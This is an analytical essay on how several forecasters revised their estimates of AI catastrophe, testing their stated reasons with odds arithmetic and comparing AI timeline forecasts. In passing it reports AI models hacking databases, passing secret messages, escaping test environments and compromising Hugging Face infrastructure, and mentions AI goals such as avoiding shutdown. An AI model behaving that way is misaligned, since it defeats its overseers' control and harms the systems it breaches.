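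Someone's estimate of catastrophe can rise even when the response is better than the one they thought most likely. Suppose they see a 20% chance of an excellent response, which would leave a 10% risk of catastrophe, a 30% chance of a decent response, which would leave a 70% risk, and a 50% chance of a poor response, which would leave an 80% risk. Their overall estimate is 63%. If the response then turns out to be decent, their estimate should rise to 70%.

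Kokotajlo replied that he had more or less ruled out those good futures by 2021. That would explain why the events of the same spring moved their estimates in opposite directions, and it fits the rise in his estimate after 2020. It also means that readers can't tell from a list of events, even an accurate one, which way a person's estimate should go unless they know what that person had expected.

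The pessimist says the feeling came first and the explanation came later, on reflection. The argument about vanishing good futures is sound and may well be what had been troubling them. But the comment doesn't establish this, because someone whose gloom came from a bad month could have written the same paragraph.

Shared mood is just as hard to rule out for people who became less worried. Participants in the 2023 study also cited the policy response, as did members of other forums. One of them lowered their estimate from around 30% to around 25% because governments had taken AI seriously after GPT-4 in a way they had not predicted. People who follow the same news and discuss it with one another will give similar reasons whether or not they reached them independently. Kokotajlo's remark about OpenAI's internal priorities is the exception, because few of his readers could have known about them,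 but the removal test suggests that this reason mattered least.

### A list without a number

In 2024 someone on LessWrong asked what, if anything, had lowered people's estimates that year. One commenter replied that they had come to see training data as a way to align AI systems, because developers can shape a system's values by choosing what it learns from. They had also come to see power-seeking as a matter of degree. On an older view, almost any ambitious goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. If the strength of that tendency varies with the goal and the training, developers may be able to keep it weak.

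The author did not say how far their estimate had fallen, so readers can't apply the size test. Someone who went from 60% to 30%, a factor of 3.5 in odds, could have written the same list as someone who went from 6% to 5%, a factor of 1.2. Readers can't apply the branch ceiling either. Suppose the author began at 60% and now thinks half of the catastrophes caused by power-seeking systems would be avoided. The estimate would fall to 35% if those systems accounted for 50 of the 60 points, but only to 55% if they accounted for 10.

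The two reasons may also overlap, since good training data has less to overcome if the pull towards power is weak. The question was only about things that had lowered the estimate, so someone whose worries had grown overall could honestly have given the same list.

Dates are little help in deciding whether these ideas were news. Researchers published experiments on building human preferences into a model's early training at the beginning of 2023, but an argument can persuade a person long after it appears. By 2024 many people were also using obedient chat assistants every day. Someone might conclude that training data shapes an AI system's values either from reading the research carefully or from using a helpful assistant for months.

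In another exchange, a forum member told Kokotajlo that their estimate was at most 10%, partly because they were impressed by results from training on human feedback, and partly because they thought humanity might survive even with little progress on alignment. Kokotajlo doubted that the training method addressed deception. He also noted that an estimate that low required about an 80% chance of surviving with fairly basic precautions. He put that chance at about 10% because he thought AI would advance too quickly for companies to put the precautions in place. Their disagreement depended more on the speed of AI progress than on the training method.

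Without figures, the removal test can check only the direction of a change. If experiments showed that models trained on carefully chosen data still sought power, the person who wrote the 2024 list ought to become more worried. Even a statement of slightly greater concern would pass the test, whether their estimate had originally fallen by one point or thirty.

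## A revision from 5% to 1% described as a change of vibes

Young's post of 5 September 2025 gives figures as well as reasons, whereas the 2024 list gave only reasons. He wrote that he was "a bit less worried" about AI than a couple of years earlier, and that "vibewise" his estimate had gone from 5% to "like 1%". He had spent about 30 minutes on the post and warned that he might be very wrong. In a footnote, he called it the "information/provocation phase" of what might become a more robust calculation. He still thought AI was probably a very serious issue that needed to be understood, but not necessarily that AI should be slowed down in the next two years.

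The 5% figure is from memory, but it is near the middle of the 2–9% range from the April 2024 podcast *Nathan Young on forecasting, AI risk & regulation*. Since 1% is below that range, his estimate probably did fall. The size of the fall is less certain, because dropping to 1% would halve the odds if he started at 2% but divide them by almost ten if he started at 9%.

Young gave no deadline for either figure and did not define doom. When a reader asked what he expected in the other 95–99% of futures, he described governments that stand between many AI actors, stop any one of them from controlling everything, and tax them to pay for it. Another reader replied that a world divided among several AI systems still sounded like total human disempowerment. Young asked whether today's world, divided among about a thousand large companies, looked like that. The reader said no, because people run those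 companies.

The disagreement affects the revision as well as the estimate. One of Young's reasons for worrying less is that more companies now share the revenue from AI, which makes his world of many governed AI actors more likely. Someone who considers that world a disaster could agree that the revenue is more widely shared and still not worry less.

### Eleven considerations, four of them good news

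Young sorted his considerations into five about the risk to any civilisation roughly like ours and six about our own circumstances. The table keeps his order and labels, and its last column compares each item with how it stood in about 2023, when he held the earlier estimate.

| Consideration | Label | New since about 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity may get only one attempt at AI, and a bad outcome could become permanent | More risk | No |
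| The median forecast leaves about six years to "do AI right" | Unclear risk | Partly |
| The world is less stable than it was over the past 20 years, and China can challenge the US | More risk | Mostly not |
| People have often predicted the end of humanity, nearly always on bad grounds | Less risk | No |
| Training on text seems to align models with human wishes, but small faults in training can spread | Uncertain risk | The part about faults |
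| AI still has a lot of ground to cover, and timelines are lengthening | Less risk | Yes |
| Chips and energy may cost too much for growth to stay on trend | Uncertain risk | Partly |
| More companies share AI revenue, so governments can keep control of them | Less risk | Yes |
| Shared revenue makes very expensive data centres harder to justify | Less risk | Yes, but it rests on the same fact |
| The public is coming to understand and dislike AI | Less risk | Yes |
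| The US may "pull out all the stops" if China gets ahead | More risk | Partly |

Four of the five considerations that lower the risk involve a change. The fifth, humanity's habit of predicting its own end, isn't new, and Young doesn't say he only recently began to give it weight, so it shouldn't count as a reason for the fall in his estimate. Likewise, he could already have worried in 2023 that humanity gets only one attempt at AI, so that worry shouldn't count against the fall.

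All four changes belong to the group about our own circumstances. Young says this group seems much less important than the other, unless the risk to any civilisation like ours is about 50/50. Someone whose overall estimate is 5% presumably doesn't think the risk is that high. So the good news that has to justify a fivefold reduction comes from the group he considers less important.

### What the list can support

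A fall from 5% to 1% divides the odds by about 5.2. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that it wasn't clear why the considerations, taken together, produced that result, and asked for more explanation. The reader's puzzlement is understandable, because five considerations lower the risk but three raise it. If all eight are equally strong, three on each side cancel, and the remaining two must each divide the odds by about 2.3.

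Counting only what had changed is more favorable to Young. He doesn't say how strong each reason is, so testing the reasons against the size of his revision requires assumed strengths. The table uses one generous set and one moderate set.

| Change since about 2023 | Generous | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Longer timelines | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| More companies share the revenue | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Data centres are harder to justify | 1.2 | 1.05 |
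| Public dislike of AI | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| Product of the four | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Product after allowing for US–China rivalry (1.2 or 1.1 the other way) | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Estimate, starting from 5% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Factor still needed to reach 1% | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The moderate strengths explain about half of the four-point fall. The generous ones explain most of it, but they are hard to defend because the changes overlap. The two items about revenue rest on the same observation. If companies build fewer data centres, AI will arrive later, and the item about timelines may already include that delay.

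Some of the changes might not lower the risk at all. Young argues that governments are strong compared with companies. He points out that Tesla has no army and that no company has taken the place of the East India Company. A critic on LessWrong answered that preventing every dangerous release is harder with 20 or 30 companies racing one another than with three. Both could be right, since a state may be able to overpower any company and still fail to notice a careless one.

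The argument about data centres is weaker. Young himself mentions the reply that companies may respond to competition with ever larger training runs, hoping to find something they can dominate. A reader added that a growing share of computing power serves paying customers, so somebody will build it whether or not the leading AI companies keep the profits. If those companies fail, others can buy their data centres cheaply. A factor of 1.2 for this item is therefore generous, and the effect could run in the opposite direction.

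All four changes work by giving governments more time, more power over companies or more public support, so they can remove only the part of the risk that comes from failures of government. If that part is 60% of Young's original 5%, even perfect government would lower his estimate only to about 2%. To reach 1%, he would have to think that such failures accounted for at least 80% of the risk and that the four changes had removed nearly all of that part.

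Several critics on LessWrong similarly complained that Young hardly discusses the difficulty of controlling systems smarter than people, which they think matters most. His item on training models with text comes closest, but he labels its effect uncertain. He could reply that someone who starts at 5% must already think control is fairly likely to work, which would leave government as a large part of the remaining risk. That is reasonable, but he would need to say so for his list to support the fall from 5% to 1%.

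### A mood, many small changes or two round numbers

Young may have felt better about AI, put a number on the feeling, and then written down the considerations that came to mind. His wording suggests this, as does the half-hour, which left little time to do more than list eleven considerations. When readers pressed him, he answered that these were "vibes, not predictions". He said he had yet to do the robust calculation, so it can't have produced the 1%.

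The list is some evidence that Young was not purely rationalising. Someone who wanted to justify feeling cheerful would probably have left out the three considerations that raise the risk, and would not have asked readers to check the cost of data centres. Young also describes a shift over a couple of years, so his outlook may have changed for good, and a lasting change of outlook is harder to distinguish from a change of mind than a passing mood is.

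A "vibe" can also summarize many things a person has noticed. One LessWrong commenter defended such vibes, provided that they change with the evidence and that the person can explain to others what they are based on. Young forecasts professionally and could have made dozens of small adjustments that he didn't list. About six more reasons, each worth a factor of 1.1, would close the gap under the generous strengths, and about twelve would under the moderate ones.

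He asked what he was missing, but he listed his considerations in rough order of importance, so those he left out should mostly be minor. Two years of minor news about AI would normally include some bad news. The period would have to have been unusually encouraging for the good news to outweigh the bad by a dozen small reassurances.

Rounding explains more of the gap with fewer assumptions. Suppose Young chooses among familiar percentages such as 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and picks whichever feels closest. Then "5%" could stand for anything down to about 3.2%, and "1%" for anything up to about 1.4%. His odds could therefore have fallen by a factor of only 2.3 and still produced both figures. The generous strengths are more than enough to explain a fall of that size, but the moderate ones are somewhat too weak.

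Rounding can't fully explain the change, because 1% is below everything in Young's 2024 range. Most likely, his worry did shrink, but by a factor closer to two or three than five, and the round numbers exaggerated the drop. His considerations could justify a change of that size, though he doesn't claim that they caused it.

### Credit for saying so

Young told readers what caused his revision, which few people do when they revise an estimate. The economics writer Noah Smith made a similar admission only later, when he explained in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that an earlier post was gloomier about humanity's future because he had been in a bad mood. Young's readers could discount his 1% as soon as they saw it, but readers of Smith's earlier post could not allow for his mood.

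*Nathan Young's Shortform* contains a complaint, apparently about this post, that "an honest list of considerations" had a score of −1 on LessWrong. One critic had argued that a p(doom) is a prediction whatever its author calls it, and that predictions based on vibes pollute the community's thinking, but withdrew a downvote after rereading the caveats. Young answered that such high standards make it harder to disagree. In a comment collected in *All of Nathan Young's Comments + Replies*, he counts himself in the "make up statistics and be clear about that" camp.

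His practice seems better than the usual one of publishing the same feeling with a more confident explanation. But the critic has a point that if someone reports the cut from 5% to 1% without the word "vibewise", people who hear the number second-hand will take it for the result of a calculation.

### Timelines that lengthened, then shortened

Longer timelines are the first consideration about our own circumstances and the easiest to check. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the history of forecasts by members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Each date below is a median, the date by which Kokotajlo or his colleague Eli Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

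| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Young was right that timelines had lengthened in the months before he wrote. But he was explaining a change over a couple of years, and over that period these two forecasters moved in opposite directions. His argument also depends on how much time is left for regulation, which the predicted dates alone don't show. Between January 2024 and the summer of 2025, Kokotajlo's expected wait grew from about three and a half years to about four and a half, while Lifland's shrank from about fourteen years to eight.

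A LessWrong reader made the same objection without the figures, saying that timelines seemed longer than in early 2025 but not longer than in 2023. If the objection is right, the largest of the generous strengths no longer applies, and the remaining items would lower Young's estimate from 5% to only about 2.8%.

Forecast timelines kept getting longer until January 2026. Some newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the AI Futures Project's earlier most likely year with later medians, which the project complained about. People who followed the headlines could have been much more reassured than people who read the forecasts.

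By April, both forecasters had reversed direction and brought their AGI medians forward by about a year and a half (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo now thought the length of software tasks that models can complete, as measured by the AI testing organisation METR, was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

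The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

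All of them now expect that in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will be so useful that a company would sooner fire its human researchers than do without it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance that AI research will be automated in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. But he agrees that timelines should be shorter, and thinks many people should have shortened theirs months earlier.

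Even on Mowshowitz's more cautious view, one of Young's reasons is no longer true, so the removal test applies. If longer timelines had divided Young's odds by 1.6, removing that reason should raise them from 1% to about 1.6%. The time left is also much shorter now than it seemed in 2023. If that multiplies the odds by 1.6 again, his estimate should be about 2.5%.

The argument that companies would struggle to justify their data centres has weakened too. In April the AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold a year and had reached the $10 billion range. Spending on computing power may still be split among more companies, but there is plainly more money for it.

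Young does not appear to have published a newer figure. In a forum comment from around the start of 2026, he still thought it "very likely not the end of the world", which is consistent with either 5% or 1%. He wrote that before the forecasts shortened. If he now said 2% or 3%, that would suggest timelines had played a real part in the earlier fall.

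## An estimate cut tenfold by explicit discounts, then restored

Young did not quantify each consideration, but Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, put a number on almost every step. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, published in June 2025, he calculated an inside-view estimate of about 31%, then applied three discounts that lowered it to under 3%. Fourteen months later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, he withdrew two of the discounts and weakened the third.

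Robins made the 2025 cut within a single post and already believed the figure was 1–5% before he started writing, so it isn't a revision in the usual sense. The same two questions still apply, and readers don't have to invent strengths for the discounts because Robins supplied them himself. His later post explains why he stopped believing in those strengths.

### Eleven claims and two headline figures

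Robins took his framework from Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within our lifetimes at roughly 50%. Shapira lists eleven claims and argues that anyone who rejects the case for doom must accept at least one of them. Robins merged two claims about safe development into a single claim that humans would notice a misaligned AGI and stop it in time. He then gave each claim a probability, except the claim that worrying about doom is bad reasoning, which he thought counted equally against both sides.

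| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Humans would stop a misaligned AGI in time | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
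| People can solve the alignment of superintelligent AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Once they solve it, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A misaligned superintelligence would spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Inside view** | 30.63% | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| **Headline estimate** | 2.76% | 3.38% | 17.42% |

The middle column shows why Robins now quotes his 2025 estimate as 3.38%. Soon after posting, he read a study by Anthropic of "agentic misalignment", harmful behaviour by models acting on their own, and cut his estimate of the chance that AGI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. That halved his estimate of the chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe and raised his inside view to 37.5%. He updated the post on his own site on 23 June, but the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum still has the earlier figure.

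### Three multipliers

Robins multiplied his inside-view estimate by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed calm. Together the three multipliers cut the estimate to 9% of its original value.

He called these numbers "Bayes factors" but applied them to the probability instead of the odds. The table shows how much each one changed the odds, starting from a probability of 37.5%.

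| Discount | Multiplier | Odds divided by, if used as a Bayes factor | Odds divided by, as Robins used it | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed predictions of doom | 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 28.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.6% |
| Calm insiders | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4% |
| All three | 0.09 | 11 | 17 | 3.4% |

If Robins had applied the factors to the odds, he would have reached 5.1%. The mistake matters more for higher estimates. Robins's method would take someone who was certain of doom down to 9%, whereas a true Bayes factor would leave them at 100%. A forum commenter called Jason noticed that the headline estimate could only fall between 0% and 9%, whatever Robins thought of Shapira's eleven claims. Jason also suspected that Robins might have chosen other multipliers if the claims had given a different total.

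### Whether the discounts deserved their strength

Robins knew that the discount for failed predictions had a flaw, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. When the two debated in July 2025, Shapira argued that people in 2025 would look back on a history without extinctions even if humanity were going to die out in 2027, so they can't tell from that history whether it will. Robins conceded that he shouldn't have called the discount a Bayes factor and offered to raise the multiplier to 0.8 or 0.85.

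He may have conceded too much. Some of the failed predictions on his list, such as Malthusian famine and permanent world tyranny, would have left plenty of witnesses if they had come true. Their failure is therefore some evidence that alarming arguments about the future tend to be wrong, and a factor of 1.3 seems reasonable for such general evidence.

The superforecaster discount accounted for most of the reduction. Robins based it on the 0.12% figure from the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, treating this as the typical view of people with proven forecasting skill. But Jeroen Willems pointed out in a comment that the organisers had chosen that group for its scepticism. Peter Wildeford, who had taken part in the study, added that many of the sceptics thought AI could be enormously important but doubted that it would wipe people out. Wildeford's own p(doom) was 20–30%, of which literal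 extinction made up less than 5 percentage points.

Robins's own statements are also hard to reconcile with a factor of 5. In the same post he wrote that anyone who puts doom below 1% is overconfident, which would include the group he was deferring to. On the podcast he said he wouldn't much trust a prediction made before about mid-2023, and the study's forecasts were older than that.

Later results weakened the case for so much deference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, in which all the study's sceptics had taken part. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. Across all the questions,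 people's accuracy barely correlated with how worried they were about long-term risks. These results undercut the idea that good forecasters have earned special trust on extinction, but they don't support their more worried opponents either.

The discount for calm insiders had the weakest premise. Robins argued that developers and officials are not suicidal, so if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believed AI would kill his child, he would "pull the plug". Robins named Amodei as the only apparent exception among company heads. Yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several earlier warnings from insiders, including Altman's description of superintelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of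 an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

Robins could reply that the companies kept building, and that their actions are better evidence than their words. But a company that fears the technology may keep building because it expects its rivals to. If a company that knew of grave danger were 80% as likely to continue as one that knew there was none, the right factor would be 1.25 instead of 1.7. One commenter, a self-described government official, said Robins vastly overestimated officials' expertise and advised him to ignore officials altogether.

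On the podcast, Robins narrowed the group to people with privileged information, such as senior staff at AI companies and intelligence agencies. Shapira answered that even the best-informed person in 2023 probably knew less about where AI was heading than ordinary followers of the subject did two years later. Narrowing the group also makes the discount harder to check, because outsiders can't easily tell what its members privately believe.

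### One doubt counted three times

All three discounts rest on the same idea, that a person who reaches 37.5% by reasoning alone has probably made a mistake that wiser or better-informed people have avoided. Superforecasters know that past predictions of doom failed and that AI companies are still building. If they had already allowed for both facts, Robins should have applied only the factor of 5, which gives an estimate of 10.7%. If his factors are right, any estimate from 5.1% to 10.7% is defensible, depending on how much the discounts overlap.

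His published 3.38% is therefore too low by his own numbers, because his three factors don't support a cut that large even if they are fully independent. The discounts could still justify a large cut. Someone who accepts a factor of 5 for the superforecasters has good reason to go from 37.5% to around 10%. Most of the dispute is over whether that factor should be 5 or closer to 1.

### A number that "seemed far too high"

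In 2026, Robins wrote that he had reduced his inside view because it had "seemed far too high for me". In his 2025 post, however, he presented the discounts as further evidence to combine with a starting estimate. He also admitted there that his answer landed in the middle of the 1–5% range he had believed in beforehand. He warned readers that this was a red flag for confirmation bias, but promised that he hadn't set out to confirm his earlier view.

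In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira asked Robins to forget the mathematics and give his intuitive estimate, and Robins said 3%. When Shapira remarked on the coincidence, Robins replied that he had already been thinking in terms of these discounts, and that they had produced the intuition. That is plausible, since a person can weigh expert opinion for years without writing down a multiplier. But someone would also sincerely say this if the intuition had come first and the discounts had followed.

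When the Anthropic study raised his inside view by seven points, Robins left the multipliers unchanged and let his headline estimate rise to 3.38%. This is weak evidence that he wasn't aiming for a fixed number, since he could have strengthened the multipliers to offset the increase. But 3.38% was still well within his old range, so he had no need to.

The other detail suggests the opposite. During the debate he raised the multipliers to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which took his estimate to about 8%. He accepted the new figure but said his gut feeling was still about 5%. If the discounts had been producing his intuition, we might expect it to change with them. Perhaps an hour was too short for it to adjust, or perhaps it had another source, such as the ordinary expectation that life will go on.

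The low figure could still be reasonable. A chain of guesses about superintelligence can easily go wrong, and a strong feeling that its result is too high may reflect real knowledge that the chain leaves out. But that would be a single discount for distrust of the model, and Robins would have had to say how much he trusted the feeling. By giving three separate reasons, he made the low figure look better supported than it was.

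### The sum in 2026

In August 2026 Robins dropped the discounts for failed predictions and calm insiders. He replaced the superforecaster multiplier with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% to his own inside view of 42.22%:

0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 = 17.42

Taking an average is more like applying the old discount than it looks, because multiplying an estimate by 0.2 has almost the same effect as giving 80% of the weight to a group whose estimate is close to zero. Robins himself describes the old discount as an 80% weight.

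He says that new evidence raised his estimate modestly and that most of the increase came from changing his model, which the arithmetic supports. With the new inside view of 42.22% and the old discounts, which divided the odds by 17, his estimate would have been about 4.1%. Applying the new method to the old inside view of 37.5% would have given about 15.5%.

| | Inside view of 37.5% | Inside view of 42.22% |
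|---|---|---|
| Old discounts | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| New method | 15.5% | 17.4% |

The rise in the inside view therefore accounts for 0.7 of the 14 percentage points if we count it first and 1.9 if we count it last, or between 5% and 13% of the increase. The order changes the share, as it did for Mira, but the new method accounts for nearly all of the increase either way.

We can also divide the change in method into smaller changes. Robins calculated the headline estimate mostly by multiplying, so each change scales it by roughly the same factor, whatever order we apply them in.

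| Change | Headline multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lowering the superforecasters' weight from 80% to 60% | 2.0 |
| Dropping the discount for calm insiders | 1.67 |
| Dropping the discount for failed predictions | 1.33 |
| Raising the inside view | 1.12 |
| Adding the superforecasters' own 0.88% | 1.03 |

The weight on the superforecasters, which Robins calls "largely arbitrary", has the largest effect. If he had kept it at 80% and made every other change, he would have published an estimate of about 9%.

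### Evidence and method overlap

Robins's division between new evidence and a new model is a fair way to account for the change, but some of the evidence he counts as new isn't very new. Three probabilities in his inside view changed. He became surer that AGI will arrive by 2040 and less sure that intelligence leads to moral goodness, and each change alone would have raised his estimate by 4.4 points. He also became more confident that humans would stop a rogue system, which alone would have lowered it by 3.5 points.

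The debate partly explains the change about moral goodness. In July 2025 Robins told Shapira that he could plausibly put that claim at 20% or even 15%, but wanted to hear from someone who defended it first. A year later he settled on 15%. He cites models that hacked into databases or passed secret messages while stating that this was wrong, but he calls the evidence fairly weak and says his "vibes" had also moved away from belief in objective moral truths. If he had left that claim at 30%, his inside view would have been 38.1%, hardly higher than in 2025, so his other updates from a year of dramatic AI news almost cancelled out.

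Some of the change in method does rest on evidence. Robins lowered the superforecasters' weight from 80% to 60% partly because they had been so wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad. That result came a month after his first post, so he couldn't have used it then. Whether it justifies lowering the weight to 60%, 75% or 30% is a matter of taste.

In dropping the historical discount, Robins was correcting his reasoning, and all his reasons were available in 2025. He now thinks failed prophecies by cranks and religious zealots are the wrong comparison, since leading scientists are among those warning about AI. He had already distinguished AI warnings from crackpot ones on the podcast, and mentioned the Nobel laureates who took them seriously. He also now considers the missing-witness problem fatal, though he mentioned it in the original post as a minor caveat.

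### When the insiders stopped being calm

The discount for calm insiders is one of the few reasons that can be checked against what its author said in advance. In the 2025 debate, Robins promised to make that discount much weaker if people deep inside the companies began to signal worry. On the superforecasters, he said he would substantially change his mind if their estimates had risen or if the 2023 group turned out to be unrepresentative.

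By August 2026 the insiders were worried. Robins cites a July statement, signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, that asked the US government to help "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". He also cites repeated warnings from Amodei, and admissions by OpenAI and Anthropic that they couldn't reliably keep their models inside test environments. LawAI (2026), an institute that studies AI law, describes how OpenAI's agents escaped such an environment in July and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. It also notes that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute announced serious containment failures around the same time.

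Robins removed the discount as he had promised, so his estimate passes the removal test. Readers can rarely check this for other authors, because few say beforehand what would make them abandon a reason.

He gives two reasons for removing the discount, and they are in tension. He says that insiders now talk differently about the risk, but also that their earlier silence was never good evidence. He now thinks some developers had always considered the risk worth taking, some welcomed the idea of AI replacing humanity, and others wanted to stop but felt trapped in a race. Officials may have missed the danger or feared for their careers. If that is right, the discount was a mistake from the start, regardless of what happened in 2026.

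Robins raised his estimate only to where it stood before the discount, which suggests he mainly believes the discount was a mistake. If he still trusted insiders as much as he did in 2025, he would have counted their alarm as evidence of danger, just as he had counted their calm as evidence of safety, and raised his odds further.

The officials' behaviour is weaker evidence than the employees' statement, because a government can restrict AI models without thinking that AI might kill everyone. In June the Trump administration restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because, by Robins's account, it feared that foreign adversaries would use them for cyberattacks.

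The same incidents also gave him a reason to lower his estimate. He took them as "warning shots" which showed that danger would probably appear gradually and which had prompted companies and governments to respond, so he raised the chance of stopping a rogue AI from 20% to 30%. His reasoning is consistent, but it means that his inside view fell because of a bad summer for AI safety.

### Averaging two different questions

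The two numbers in Robins's average measure different things. His 42.22% covers extinction and, it seems, some less deadly outcomes. About 9 of those percentage points come from futures in which AI is harmless or aligned with its makers' wishes and people still fail to "enjoy peace", perhaps because of war or a lasting dictatorship. The superforecasters estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). That threshold is far below extinction, but it excludes a permanent tyranny in which few people die.

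Robins's 2025 estimate and his first claim also both run to 2040, whereas the 0.88% is for 2050. The survey closed on 10 June, before most of the events that persuaded him to stop trusting calm insiders, so the superforecasters might have given a higher figure in August.

Much of the gap between the two numbers may come from timelines. Robins is 95% sure that AGI will arrive by 2040. Experts on the same survey panel gave a median date of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. When the institute asked experts to assume rapid AI progress by 2030, their median estimate of catastrophe by 2050 was 5%, compared with 1% under slow progress. Given his timeline, Robins should arguably compare his inside view with a forecast that assumes rapid progress. Using the experts' 5% in his calculation would give 19.9%.

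These mismatches hardly change the headline estimate because of the kind of average he used. His own inside view contributes 16.9 of the 17.4 percentage points, and the superforecasters contribute the other half point. Although their estimate gets 60% of the weight, how low it is barely affects the result. If they had said one in a million instead of 0.88%, he would have published 16.9%.

Robins acknowledges that he could have averaged the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives 4.9% with the same 60% weight. A simple average makes sense if he thinks there is a 40% chance that his model is right and a 60% chance that theirs is, while averaging log odds makes more sense if he sees both models as imperfect interpretations of the same evidence. He doesn't argue for either method, and the choice changes his estimate more than everything that happened in AI during the year.

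### Whether the higher figure had better causes

A sceptic could suspect that the 17.42% estimate has the same fault as the 3.38% one. Robins published it a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when people who follow AI were unusually frightened. He had also spent an hour on a podcast with a host who thanked him warmly for raising his estimate. In 2025 he deferred to insiders who seemed relaxed, and by 2026 they were alarmed and he had become more worried. He and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discussed how to combine the estimates, and he concluded that it was mostly a matter of judgement, so his mood could easily have affected the result.

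His individual probabilities don't suggest that he had simply become gloomier. He left six of the nine unchanged and became more hopeful about stopping a rogue system, whereas a frightened person might have become less hopeful. Mood could more easily have affected the 60% weight and the choice of average, because he had no evidence for either. Unlike the first post, the 2026 post doesn't give the figure he believed before doing the calculation, which makes it harder to judge.

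Robins's estimate is less stable than its decimals suggest. He said on the podcast that his 95% error bars would run from about one in a thousand to 80% or 90%, a range that easily includes both headline figures. His response if AI companies' employees go quiet again would be a better test of his reasoning. He now thinks their silence was never reassuring, so renewed silence shouldn't lower his estimate. If it does, the alarm of 2026 probably affected him more than his calculation allows.

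## Yoshua Bengio's greater optimism, reported without a number

Yoshua Bengio declines to give a numerical estimate, unlike Robins, who published his to two decimal places. Modern AI rests partly on earlier research by Bengio, a computer scientist who works at the Université de Montréal. In January 2026 he said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He credited the change to research on a design called Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025. He was now "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals.

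Records from 2023 confirm Bengio's memory of how worried he was. Fortune (2023) reported in May that he felt "lost", and according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said in August that adjusting to ChatGPT had taken him all winter and much of the spring. However, the "big margin" covers only the year before the interview. He had the rough idea for Scientist AI by about mid-2024, so some of his desperation may have eased before that year began.

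Goldman's headline says Bengio had become more optimistic about "humanity's future", but the reason he gave was narrower. He had been desperate because he knew of no solution, and now he thought he had one.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Developers train today's chatbots first to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people reward. Bengio thinks both stages can produce goals that nobody chose, such as avoiding shutdown. Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely a statement is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling most text as a record that somebody made a claim, and keeping a separate format for facts such as proved theorems and program outputs. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor could then explain their claims as a shared false belief.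 Training would score the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, and never on the effects of its answers, so nothing would reward it for steering people. Ordinary software would use the same predictor to estimate how likely each answer was to cause harm, and would withhold the answer if the risk was too high.

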